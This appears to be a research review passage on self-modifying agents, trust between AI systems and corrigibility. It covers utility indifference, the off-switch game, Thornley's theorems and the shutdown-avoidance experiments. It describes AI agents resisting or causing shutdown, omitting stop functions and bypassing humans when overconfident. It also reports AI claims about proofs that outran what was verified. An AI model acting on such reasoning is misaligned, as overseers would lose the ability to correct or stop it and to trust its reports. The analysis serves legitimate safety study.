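Strategy stealing lets the agent copy a better program instead of becoming it. In the sketch's example, the environment rewards a dance that the agent only partly remembers, and a rival program has all the steps. If the agent can compute the rival's next move, it can make that move itself. If it can't, it may gain by handing over control, even though the environment is fair. Demski's imitation conjecture about early policy selection has the same limit. The sketch acknowledges that one program must be clearly more powerful than all the others, which excludes a selector trying to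 build something more powerful than itself.

Conditional trust fails in simple cases. Suppose U is 1 if a hidden coin shows heads and 0 otherwise, and let φ be "the coin shows heads". The left side of the equation is then 1. If the next stage will not see the coin, it will still estimate U at one half, so the right side is one half. The two sides agree only if the next stage will know whether φ is true. The result therefore requires the assumption only for statements that the next stage is sure to have settled, such as which action the agent took.

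A commenter objected that logical inductors never become certain of some true statements. The author replied that such statements do not matter to the proof, but also said they had become less confident in conditional trust in general. Nobody in the discussion proved that logical inductors have even the restricted property.

The argument also fails if the agent sometimes explores, because it then doesn't always take the option it rates highest. But without exploration, as in early policy selection, its estimates for the options it avoids become unreliable. Another problem is that the proof uses exact equalities, which an inductor satisfies only in the limit.

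### Policies that respond to whole belief states

Neither of these agents is updateless. Applying UDT to an agent that learns by thinking requires deciding what its policy responds to. Demski and colleagues replace the observation with the agent's complete table of beliefs, because a list of observations would leave out everything the agent had worked out. An updateless selector would then have to average the utility of its choices over all the tables the successor might hold.

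A policy needs an action for every possible later table, and there are far too many of them. If a later table gives each of 1,000 sentences a probability in whole percentages, there are about 10²⁰⁰⁴ possible tables. The selector also has no probability for any of them, because a sentence that describes a complete table has to mention every sentence in it, which makes it much longer than any sentence the inductor has given a probability so far.

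Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian Logical Induction, which Demski and colleagues describe from his unpublished work, supplies the missing probabilities. It starts with an inductor that already obeys the basic rules of probability at each stage. It keeps that inductor's probabilities for "small" sentences, apart from some rounding, and follows three rules to add probabilities for "large" sentences, including those that describe whole tables.

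- If tomorrow's table is Q, the probability of any statement is whatever Q lists for it.
- If two future tables are given, the one for the later day takes precedence.
- Today's probability of a statement is the average of what tomorrow's possible tables list for it, weighted by the probability of each table.

Suppose a statement has probability 0.6 today and tomorrow's table will list either 0.9 or 0.5. The last rule then requires the first table to have probability 0.25 and the second 0.75, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. Learning which table has arrived counts as an observation, so the inductor's change in probability becomes an ordinary update. The averaging law that Garrabrant and colleagues prove for the long run holds here by construction.

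However, an inductor can also obey these rules by being certain that tomorrow's table will be the same as today's. It would then have given probability zero to every change of mind that occurs. Its small beliefs would probably conflict with this certainty, since an inductor learns that its probabilities keep changing. Demski and colleagues therefore regard the construction as incomplete.

UDT 1.0 also has to estimate what happens if it responds to a particular table with a particular action. The sentences describing these cases are also large, while the agent's knowledge about consequences is mostly in small sentences. Demski and colleagues suggest two further conditions. Under *real-value coherence*, the expectation of A plus the expectation of B equals the expectation of A + B. Under *universal instantiation*, proposed by Soto, an agent that believes a general statement also believes its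 instances, however long they are. For example, an agent that believes "whatever my table, pressing green pays 10 dollars" would believe this of each specific table.

Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that some version of these conditions would allow UDT 1.0 to work under logical uncertainty and lead to a better tiling theorem. Demski and Soto had earlier specified a version of UDT for agents with limited computation by adding other conditions, but Demski and colleagues say it was not a very good version and led to no tiling theorem.

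### An error that vanishes on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience* instead examines whether the error ε in its weakened form of Theorem 3 disappears as the agent learns. The manuscript lists no author and shows no sign of peer review, so its proofs need independent checking.

The manuscript considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns by testing hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended action and a promised reward. Let *e*ₜ be the amount by which the agent prefers some self-modifying action to its best ordinary one in round *t*, or zero if it has no such preference. In Theorem 3, *e*ₜ is exactly zero. For this agent, the manuscript claims only that the average (*e*₁ + … + *e*_T)/T tends to zero as the number of rounds T grows.

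An average can hide large errors if they become rare. Suppose *e*ₜ is 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 in all others. The average is 0.01 after a thousand rounds and 0.00002 after a million, but the agent keeps having rounds in which it strongly prefers to modify itself. This is tolerable for decisions that the agent can take again, but one such round is enough for the agent to rewrite itself permanently.

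The manuscript gives three sets of conditions under which the average vanishes. In one, the agent's choice in one situation is no evidence about its choice in another, and a single ordinary action is the best response to anything it might do in the other situation. Another drops the independence requirement but still requires the agent's chosen action to be best whatever it does in the other situation. The agent can check this condition from its own estimates, although it may then settle for less than the best possible result. The two-button game satisfies neither of these two sets, because which button is better depends on which one the agent presses in the other situation.

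Both sets of premises also assume that the action with the highest true value is an ordinary one. This is most of what a tiling theorem is meant to show, so these versions mainly show that the agent's estimates will come to reflect this assumed fact about its environment.

In the remaining route, the agent commits to trying every pair of ordinary action and later response infinitely often, but in an ever smaller share of rounds. It then learns the value of every pair and finds the best one. If it played the two-button game repeatedly, it would discover that pressing green twice pays 10 dollars. Under Fine-Grained Fairness, it could also learn the value of soldering without doing it. Exploration spoils the one-step sketch but not this proof, because rare exploratory rounds don't affect the average in the limit.

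An agent that chooses only once cannot use this approach, and each modification may still force only one response. The argument also assumes that the selector and successor share a single inductor. If the successor has its own, the selector must compare two sets of probabilities, and the manuscript does not resolve this case.

### When one inductor should trust another

Demski is working with Anson Berns on the case of two inductors, which is his model of human and AI progress. He describes the project in a 2026 post, *what comes with cheap math*. According to MATS, Demski now prioritizes agents that update on what they learn, because he wants a model somewhat closer to what happens in leading AI companies.

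The project adapts a criterion from the philosophy of deference, which Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, apply to AI. A selector *totally trusts* a successor if, for every quantity X and threshold *t*,

E[X | the successor expects X to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*.

If the selector and the successor have the same values, this condition holds exactly when the selector would be willing to let the successor make any decision. Herrmann and colleagues take this theorem from Dorst and colleagues (2021).

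In an example from the paper, two states *a* and *b* are equally likely. The successor will give *a* a probability of 0.8 if *a* is the actual state, and *b* a probability of 0.9 if *b* is. A bet on the right state wins 1 and a bet on the wrong one loses 1. The selector expects to earn nothing by guessing but 1 by delegating, since the successor always gives the actual state the higher probability. The selector can delegate without adopting the successor's probabilities. If it learned that the successor gives *a* a probability of 0.8, it would be certain of *a*.

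An overconfident successor fails the test. Suppose that when the successor gives an event a probability of 90 per cent, the selector thinks the event is only 60 per cent likely. If a ticket that pays 1 dollar when the event happens costs 80 cents, the successor will buy it and the selector will expect to lose 20 cents. The selector would therefore rather make at least one decision itself.

The self-trust theorem shows that an inductor has a similar property with respect to its own later stages, in the long run and with limited precision. It does not show that an inductor has this property with respect to a separate inductor. Demski and Berns therefore examine whether particular proposals for building a trustworthy AI would satisfy the criterion. Berns has concentrated on negative results and Demski on positive ones.

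The criterion becomes much stricter when the successor may have different values. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that a selector willing to delegate every decision must rank actions the same way as the successor once it knows the successor's beliefs and values. Delegating only certain kinds of decisions can be reasonable with much less agreement. But a more capable successor may face different decisions than the selector would have, so a selector that hands over control permanently can't easily limit delegation this way.

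The project's own results are still provisional. Demski and Berns produced most of them with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 and had it check the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematics. Demski had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems, and he had several times found large gaps between the AI's claims and what Lean had verified. He was rewriting the results himself to judge them.

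He also lists limits that would remain even if the proofs were correct. The model leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, which are predictions that help make themselves true. It covers only "outer alignment", which is whether the training objective is the right one, and not whether training produces a system that pursues it. The agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The model also leaves out updatelessness, so even a successor that passed the test could refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

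## Keeping the selector able to stop or correct the successor

A selector can test a successor carefully and still find out later that it chose badly. If the selector still exists by then, it can try to switch the successor off or change its values. The successor usually has a reason to resist, like the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues, because it will achieve less by its present values if someone stops it or gives it different ones.

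Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as correction. They require at least that it

- tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off,
- does not manipulate or deceive its programmers,
- repairs broken safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least reports them, and
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

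Without the last requirement, a successor could obey every order to stop while the machines it had built kept running. A policy that can replace itself could also stop obeying after the first replacement.

Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to resist correction, and they reject the approach of adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button. An agent that would gain from misleading its programmers still has a reason to look for ways to influence them that the penalties do not cover. Soares and colleagues think nobody should build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is expected to fail.

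### Paying the agent to shut down

Soares and colleagues study shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function U_N, which is their first and possibly flawed attempt to state their goals, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into one function U that gives the agent

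1. an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button,
2. no incentive to prevent the press,
3. no incentive to cause the press,
4. an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too, and
5. otherwise the same aims as U_N.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work well. Suppose ordinary work is worth 100 units and the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. The agent can give up 1 of those units to lower the probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9.

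| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 89.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| 200 | 150 | 109.1 | 189.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only when the reward is close to the value of its work. But that value changes as the agent learns. If the agent wins a lottery and expects its work to be worth 150, a reward of 100 is too low, so the agent has a reason to block the button.

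*Utility indifference*, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward to match. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that took action *a* and then sees the press receives U_S + f(*a*), where

f(*a*) = E[U_N | no press, *a*] − E[U_S | press, *a*].

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. It will not sacrifice any of its work to make a press more or less likely, and it shuts down if someone presses the button.

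However, this adjustment removes the incentive to pass on the shutdown behaviour. Suppose the agent writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. It can do work worth 100 if the machinery cannot be stopped, but only 99 if it fits a stop function. If someone presses the button, U_S is 0 with the stop function and −1,000 without it. With the stop function, f is 99 − 0 = 99, so the agent gets 0 + 99 = 99 after a press. Without it, f is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, so the agent gets −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. The agent therefore leaves out the stop function to gain 1 unit, and would do so even if U_S without it were minus a billion.

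The subtraction in the formula compensates the agent for any damage it does to its own ability to shut down. LessWrong's entry *utility indifference* describes an earlier version with a similar offset and warns readers never to put a negative sign in front of a utility function. A more basic problem is that, before any press, the agent behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is certain no press will come, and such an agent has no use for a shutdown mechanism.

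The agent also has a reason to arrange for its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 and builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive behaviour after bad news so that people will shut it down. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might fix this problem, but they find the machinery problem harder to fix. Armstrong's version avoids the machinery problem but can make the agent accept bad gambles.

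Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch when an agent modifies itself among the aims of this research. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, claims to come close to this with a safety layer that lets authorised people change an agent's goals. He proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes, where agents have an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. Hostile universes may contain forces strong enough to break it.

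It is also unclear how much effort an agent should put into keeping itself stoppable. An agent that put this above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Nor is it clear what shutting down means when an agent is halfway through constructing a building, since stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) drops the requirement that the agent should not seek its own shutdown. It proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it escapes human control it switches itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might do something harmful to make people press the button. The paper argues that this danger is not so serious and that an agent with access to its own button would simply press it.

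### The off-switch game

None of these compensatory rewards gives the agent a reason to value its selector's judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides one by making the agent uncertain about what its selector wants. In the game, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

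Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human never makes a mistake, she allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*.

This is above 0 when *e* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e* and acting at once is worth 8.5, so waiting is better only when *e* is below about 9.5 per cent.

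| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for an unerring human | Waiting is best up to an error rate of | Above that rate, the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −11 | 3 | 18% | switches itself off |
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% | switches itself off |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% | acts without permission |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | acts without permission |

A more confident successor thus tolerates less error from its selector. This also holds when it is confident that the action is bad, but the only harm then is that it switches itself off when it could have been useful. It is dangerous when it expects the action to be good, because it then bypasses the human.

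Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse if the human is perfectly rational, and that it is strictly better if the action might be either good or bad. A robot that is certain what the human wants defers only if she never errs. They also consider a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting beats the next best option by

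σ² × (the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with the action's value) − |μ| × (the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess).

The more uncertain the robot is about an action's value, the more attractive it is to wait for the human's decision, as long as that decision carries information about the value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

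Deferring is not always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Making a robot less certain than its evidence warrants also makes it less useful. But an overconfident robot might believe that an action is good with probability 0.95 when the correct probability is 0.6. If the human errs 20 per cent of the time, the true expected value is 3.2 for waiting and −2 for acting. The robot instead calculates 7.4 for waiting and 8.5 for acting, so it acts without giving her the chance to stop it, even though she needs that chance here.

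Uncertainty also fails to help if the robot is uncertain about the wrong things. Soares and colleagues imagine a system whose programmers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist being turned off, because that would stop it from drugging people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of their model, which is that the robot can learn only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed from those sources and then decide by itself.

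*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human. It argues that uncertainty alone is not enough for safety. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no ranking between two outcomes, even if one improves. With non-Archimedean utilities, one value can outrank another so strongly that no amount of the lesser makes up for a loss of the greater.

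### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley arrived at incomplete preferences by proving theorems about why agents interfere with shutdown buttons. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the first theorem. An agent can leave its button alone or make a press more or less likely. It will make a press less likely if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and more likely if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

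The theorem does not need a utility function. It assumes that

- the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available,
- the agent prefers a higher chance of something better, and does not care if probability shifts between equally good prospects,
- the agent plans by predicting its later choices and working back from them, and
- the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the button.

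Such an agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two prospects. Another of Thornley's theorems shows that this is rare if the agent's preferences are complete. Suppose an agent makes money for its user and considers a short run that earns $100 exactly as good as a long run that earns $150. Raising the long run's earnings to $151 gives the agent a reason to prevent shutdown, and raising the short run's earnings to $101 instead gives it a reason to cause shutdown. Soares and colleagues had the same difficulty setting the reward for shutting down.

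Thorstad accepts the proof of the first theorem but thinks we can infer little from it about what an agent does when asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant off the ground than leave it, yet drops it when told to. A request to shut down can similarly change what an agent prefers, because it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. An agent that cares about human wishes would also distinguish a history in which it obeys the request from one in which it blocks the button, so the theorem's last assumption would no longer hold.

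Thornley expects that training an agent to reliably object to resisting shutdown will be difficult, because what counts as resistance depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent resists shutdown if it delays it by manipulating its user, but not if it does such good work that the user wants to keep it running. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly aligned agent can still care enough about people to avoid causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

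This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the theorem as a proof that advanced AI will resist. It is less reassuring for a selector, because the selector most needs the button when the successor's values or beliefs have turned out badly. A successor that heeds a warning out of respect for human wishes already has much of what the selector was trying to ensure. A successor that treats the warning only as evidence may ignore it if confident enough that the selector is mistaken, as in the off-switch game.

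Experiments with language models are inconclusive. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply, so much of it may have come from unclear instructions. Thorstad also points out that the task involved no serious harm.

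### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. In the example above, the agent would prefer a long run that earns $151 to a long run that earns $150, but would have no preference between either long run and any short run. "No preference" here means that the agent chooses at random, even if one of the runs is improved by a million dollars.

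Together with some further conditions, POST implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring its own effect on how long it will run. Suppose that if the agent leaves its shutdown button alone, it is equally likely to shut down early, with a utility of 10, or run on, with a utility of 100. Interfering with the button would reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 1 per cent but lower the utility of either outcome by 1. An ordinary agent would interfere, because doing so raises its expected utility from 55 to about 98. A POST-agent would leave the button alone, because interfering lowers its utility in both cases, from 10 to 9 if it shuts down early and from 100 to 99 if it runs on.

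An agent that chooses at random between run lengths might resist shutdown half the time if one option guaranteed a short run and the other a long one. When each option leaves some chance of every length, as in the example, the agent can compare the options length by length and has a definite reason not to resist.

Another worry is that incomplete preferences could give an agent a reason to modify itself. An agent that holds a long run worth $151 might swap it for a short run, since it has no preference between them, and then swap the short run for a long one worth $150, losing a dollar for nothing. If it can foresee such losses, it may want to complete its preferences, and POST would then not tile. Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, for instance by refusing the $150 run because it has already given up a better one of the same length. Some philosophers consider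 it irrational to let past choices affect present preferences in this way, but Thornley's reply requires only that an agent can do so.

Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds, where agents collect coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The training is meant to make the agents vary the game's length at random while collecting as many coins as possible at each length. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

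Thorstad objects that this makes the agents perform worse. If a short game yields one coin and a long game yields 100, an ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score because the measure compares it only with the best agent at each length. Thorstad compares this with a man who reasons that he should not pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid. The man ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

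The loss is real, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. But an agent that always extends its game for more coins has the same reason to disable a shutdown button. A designer who wants the agent to run longer can recover some of the loss by setting the length herself.

POST also fails to cover successors if a trajectory ends when the original agent shuts down. An agent that wants to make paperclips will then prefer, among trajectories of equal length, one in which it leaves behind an unstoppable machine that keeps making them. The definition of shutdown would have to include whatever the agent has built, which is the same requirement that utility indifference failed to meet.

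### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) explicitly addresses successors. Nayebi divides the agent's utility into five parts and weights them so that no gain on the task can make up for a safety failure. The table gives weights that satisfy his conditions for a single round if the task's value is between -1 and 1 and the smallest penalty for impact is 0.1.

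| What the part rewards | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for human approval | 1 or −1 | 34 |
| Keeping the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 23 |
| Telling the truth | 1 or −1 | 22 |
| Having little irreversible impact | −1 to 0 | 21 |
| Doing the task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

An agent that waits for approval scores at least 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task. An agent that acts without approval scores at most −34 + 22 + 1 = −11, so the best policy always waits. Similar comparisons show that this policy also tells the truth and minimizes its impact, and that it pursues the task only as far as these priorities allow.

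Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this agent defers to the human no matter how often she errs, even if she is a toddler, because its reward for waiting does not depend on her judgement. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do harm, for example when a careless overseer approves everything. The agent is beneficial only if the human stops it whenever she should expect its action to turn out worse than shutdown.

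Nayebi's theorem for several rounds covers agents that create other agents. He defines the agent's "spawn" action so that each new process inherits all five parts of the utility, which makes the descendants corrigible by definition. This definition is reasonable if the designer controls the only way of creating agents. The theorem does not show that an agent would pass these values on if it could choose, or that it could not write a different successor as ordinary code. The agent would need approval to run that code, so the human would have to recognise that it was a successor.

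The theorem also allows for errors in learning and planning, but its guarantee weakens quickly. Each safety margin must exceed an allowance for the most that later rounds could add or take away. Nayebi says that a large enough weight on waiting achieves this for the first margin if the discount factor γ is below one half, and that rewards otherwise need clipping. Without clipping, the low-impact margin seems to require γ below one ninth, because the margin is at most the fourth weight and its allowance for later rounds is more than eight times that weight multiplied by γ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.1, the bound on the chance of any failure over ten rounds includes a factor of 1.1 billion, so it is informative only if the errors are extremely small compared with the margins.

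An attacker could also alter the agent so that its descendants no longer inherit the safe values. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the halting problem), which is impossible. But a selector does not have to judge every program. It can accept only those that come with a proof, as in Amin's system, or check behaviour over a limited number of steps, which Nayebi shows can be done efficiently.

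### The successor's trust in the selector

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues describe corrigibility by applying their definition of trust in the opposite direction, from the AI to the human. The AI must not want to modify the human, so it has to be content to let humans make their own decisions, including decisions to shut it down or change it.

This definition covers influence on the selector's decisions as well as tampering with the button. A successor that edits its reports so that she never considers a shutdown modifies her later decisions, much as the robot with the soldering iron modifies its own. Encouraging her to press the button also counts as interference. The definition therefore includes Soares and colleagues' requirements that an agent neither prevent nor cause its shutdown.

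A successor's trust in its selector is fragile when it depends on the successor's own estimates, as in the off-switch game. A successor that has learned far more than its selector will often be very confident, and may be right. If it trusts the selector only when it expects the selector's choice to be better than its own, it will stop trusting the selector as it improves. Nayebi's agent avoids this only because it values deference for its own sake.

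The theorems of Demski and colleagues concern an agent that might modify its own policy, and do not yet cover trust in a human. Theorem 3 assumes that the agent is certain its later choices will follow its own decision rule. A successor can't assume that its human selector's choices will follow the successor's rule, because the selector has different beliefs and makes mistakes that the successor may be able to predict.

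## Leaving the selected policy open to revision

A selector that can still correct its successor can recover from a bad policy. Early policy selection prevents this when a single early stage of the agent chooses the policy for a whole sequence of decisions, leaving the policy "locked-in," as Demski puts it.

A bad policy can be stable because the agent judges any change by the same beliefs that selected the policy. Demski and colleagues write that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so the commitments it would have chosen at that stage are basically arbitrary.

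### What it costs to fix a decision

Suppose a selector must choose between courses of action A and B. The right one is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, and the selector is 60 per cent sure that A is right. If it fixes A now, the expected value is 6. If it leaves the choice to a successor that will be right 90 per cent of the time, the expected value is 9. Fixing A is therefore better only if the commitment itself adds more than 3, for instance because other agents respond to it.

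The selector may also fix A by mistake. If it wrongly thinks that the successor will be right only half the time, it expects 6 from fixing A and 5 from leaving the choice open, so it fixes A. It also fixes A if it is overconfident, for example 95 per cent sure of A when its evidence supports only 60 per cent, because it then expects 9.5 from fixing A and 9 from leaving the choice open. Either mistake reduces the average payoff by 3, and the successor has to carry out the decision even if it can see the error.

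If the successor's judgement is sound, committing to a policy can be better than waiting only when the probabilities of what the successor may learn depend on how it would respond.

### The case for committing early

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) use the game of Chicken as their example in *Open-minded updatelessness*. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on ("dare"). One driver, Alice, gets 0 if only her opponent swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. Her opponent moves first, but can predict perfectly how she would respond to either move.

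If Alice updates on what she sees, she will swerve whenever her opponent dares, because swerving gets her −1 and crashing gets her −10. The opponent foresees this and dares. If she instead commits to daring whatever she sees, the opponent swerves and she loses nothing, so the commitment gains her 1.

Demski describes an updateless agent as wanting the option of moving first in every game. This gives it an advantage over opponents that update, because they have to adapt to whatever it has decided.

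However, whether an agent benefits from commitment depends on which opponents it expects to meet. Macé and colleagues add a "crazy" opponent who dares no matter what Alice would do. If she gives this type a probability of 5 per cent, she loses 0.5 on average by always daring and 1 by always giving way, so she should dare. At 20 per cent, she loses 2 on average by daring, so she should give way. The better policy changes at 10 per cent, and an inductor that has barely started could easily put the probability on the wrong side of that threshold.

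### Commitment races

Commitment works less well when the opponent can commit too. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same payoffs, and a driver who waits to see what the other does always swerves and loses 1. If each is 95 per cent sure that the other will wait, each expects to lose only 0.5 by committing to dare, so both commit and both lose 10.

*The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 essay that Macé and colleagues quote, compares committing to throwing one's steering wheel out of the window. Agents in a commitment race may commit before they are clever enough to do it well.

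Martín Soto points out that an agent can lose its advantage before it has seen the other's move. If Alice thinks about Bob's incentives, she may work out that he will dare, which makes swerving look best to her, so she might prefer to commit before thinking further. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski adds that choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing one action, but an agent in a race has less time to do it and must also keep its decision simple enough for others to predict.

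Separate updateless agents also have no common starting point. The later stages of one agent can coordinate because they all refer back to the same early beliefs. Two agents may have started with different beliefs, and if each ignores what it has since learned, neither can find out what the other initially believed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Soto's argument on the grounds that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it can always respond to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can safely learn anything. But it must still decide in advance which information may affect its actions, and agents with different early beliefs will decide this differently and may clash. He also doesn't expect greater intelligence to remove the problem. Greater intelligence makes it easier for an agent to beat a human at Go, but no easier to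 beat a copy of itself, and he thinks bargaining between superintelligences is more like playing against a copy.

One reader suggested that Alice should respond to a committed opponent by daring some of the time. If Bob's payoffs mirror hers and she dares more than 10 per cent of the time, he does worse by daring than by swerving, so he should regret his commitment. Soto replied that Bob might also commit to punishing any standard of fairness that differs from his own. The suggestion works if Bob considers Alice's policy before he chooses his own, but in a race he may not.

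### Beliefs that evidence cannot dislodge

An agent can also lock itself in without any opponent, through what Soto calls a trapped prior. The prior is the agent's initial set of probabilities, and it is trapped if nothing the agent learns later can change the behaviour based on it. In the example with courses A and B, suppose the selector believes there is an even chance that a powerful being exists who takes 8 from anyone who reconsiders a decision. Leaving the choice open is then worth 9 − 4 = 5, so the selector fixes A. Even if the successor later learns for certain that no such being exists, it must still follow A, and it loses 3 on average by doing so.

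In a more extreme example from Demski, an agent assigns a one-in-a-thousand probability to living in a world of lizards who pay a million dollars to anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. Under its early beliefs, refusing is worth about 1,000 dollars, while paying the mugger is worth only about 45. The agent therefore refuses, although it can see that it is on Earth and that there are no lizards. An agent that updates would have stopped considering the lizards.

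Wei Dai doubted that this problem was special to updateless agents, since an ordinary agent might permanently give up apples in the hope of a reward after death. Demski accepted the comparison but considered his own case harder to deal with. The lizards in his case reward behaviour on Earth from a world that the agent knows it is not in, so no discovery about Earth weakens their influence. Another reader expected rewards from some imaginary worlds to cancel penalties from others. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he thinks imaginary worlds would still often outweigh what the agent knows under a broad prior not designed with this in mind.

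The same problem arises without the lizards. In Demski's repeated mugging, Omega returns every week to ask for another 10 dollars because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent 100 dollars every week. By the agent's early beliefs, each payment has an expected value of 45 dollars, however many it has already made. An updateless agent will have paid 1,000 dollars after a hundred weeks and about 26,000 after fifty years, and it will never stop. If Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, the agent pays for the sake of a mathematically impossible world.

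Some readers saw nothing wrong with this, since a bet worth taking in the first week is equally worth taking in the hundredth. They are right if the bet is judged by the early beliefs, and Demski came to accept that the example mainly persuades people who already doubt that it should be judged that way.

The failure is more serious when the agent has to learn what people value. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Under one, people value rainbows, and a world full of them is worth 100. Under the other, people value puppies, which are harder to make, so a world full of them is worth 90. The agent will learn which theory is true of its world. A reader argued that an updateless agent handles this easily, since the best policy is to make whatever turns out to be valuable. Demski replied that some theories are "nosy neighbours", which also assign value to what happens in worlds where they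 are false.

| Policy | Value if each theory counts only its own world | Value if each theory counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make whatever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

With nosy neighbours, the agent still makes rainbows after learning that people value puppies. A reader doubted that such theories made sense. Demski's argument does not require them to make sense, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which he thinks is hard to remove without learning.

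### Revising the starting point

Macé and colleagues try to keep the benefits of commitment while letting an agent correct one kind of early mistake, failing to think of a possibility. A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps its policy whatever new possibilities occur to it, so the policy may even prescribe something impossible, such as a board game move that turns out to be illegal. An *open-minded* updateless agent reacts to a new possibility in two steps.

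1. It works out what probability it should have given the possibility at the start.
2. It follows the policy that would have been best from that starting point, among the policies that match what it has already done.

Suppose Alice has never considered that a driver might be crazy, and her policy is to dare. Her opponent dares, and the idea occurs to her. If she decides that she should have given it a probability of 20 per cent, the expected loss would have been 2 from daring and 1 from swerving, so she swerves. If she decides on 5 per cent, she still dares, and crashes if the opponent really is crazy. An agent that updates would swerve in both cases, because it can see that the opponent won't. Alice instead revises her prior and remains updateless with respect to the new one.

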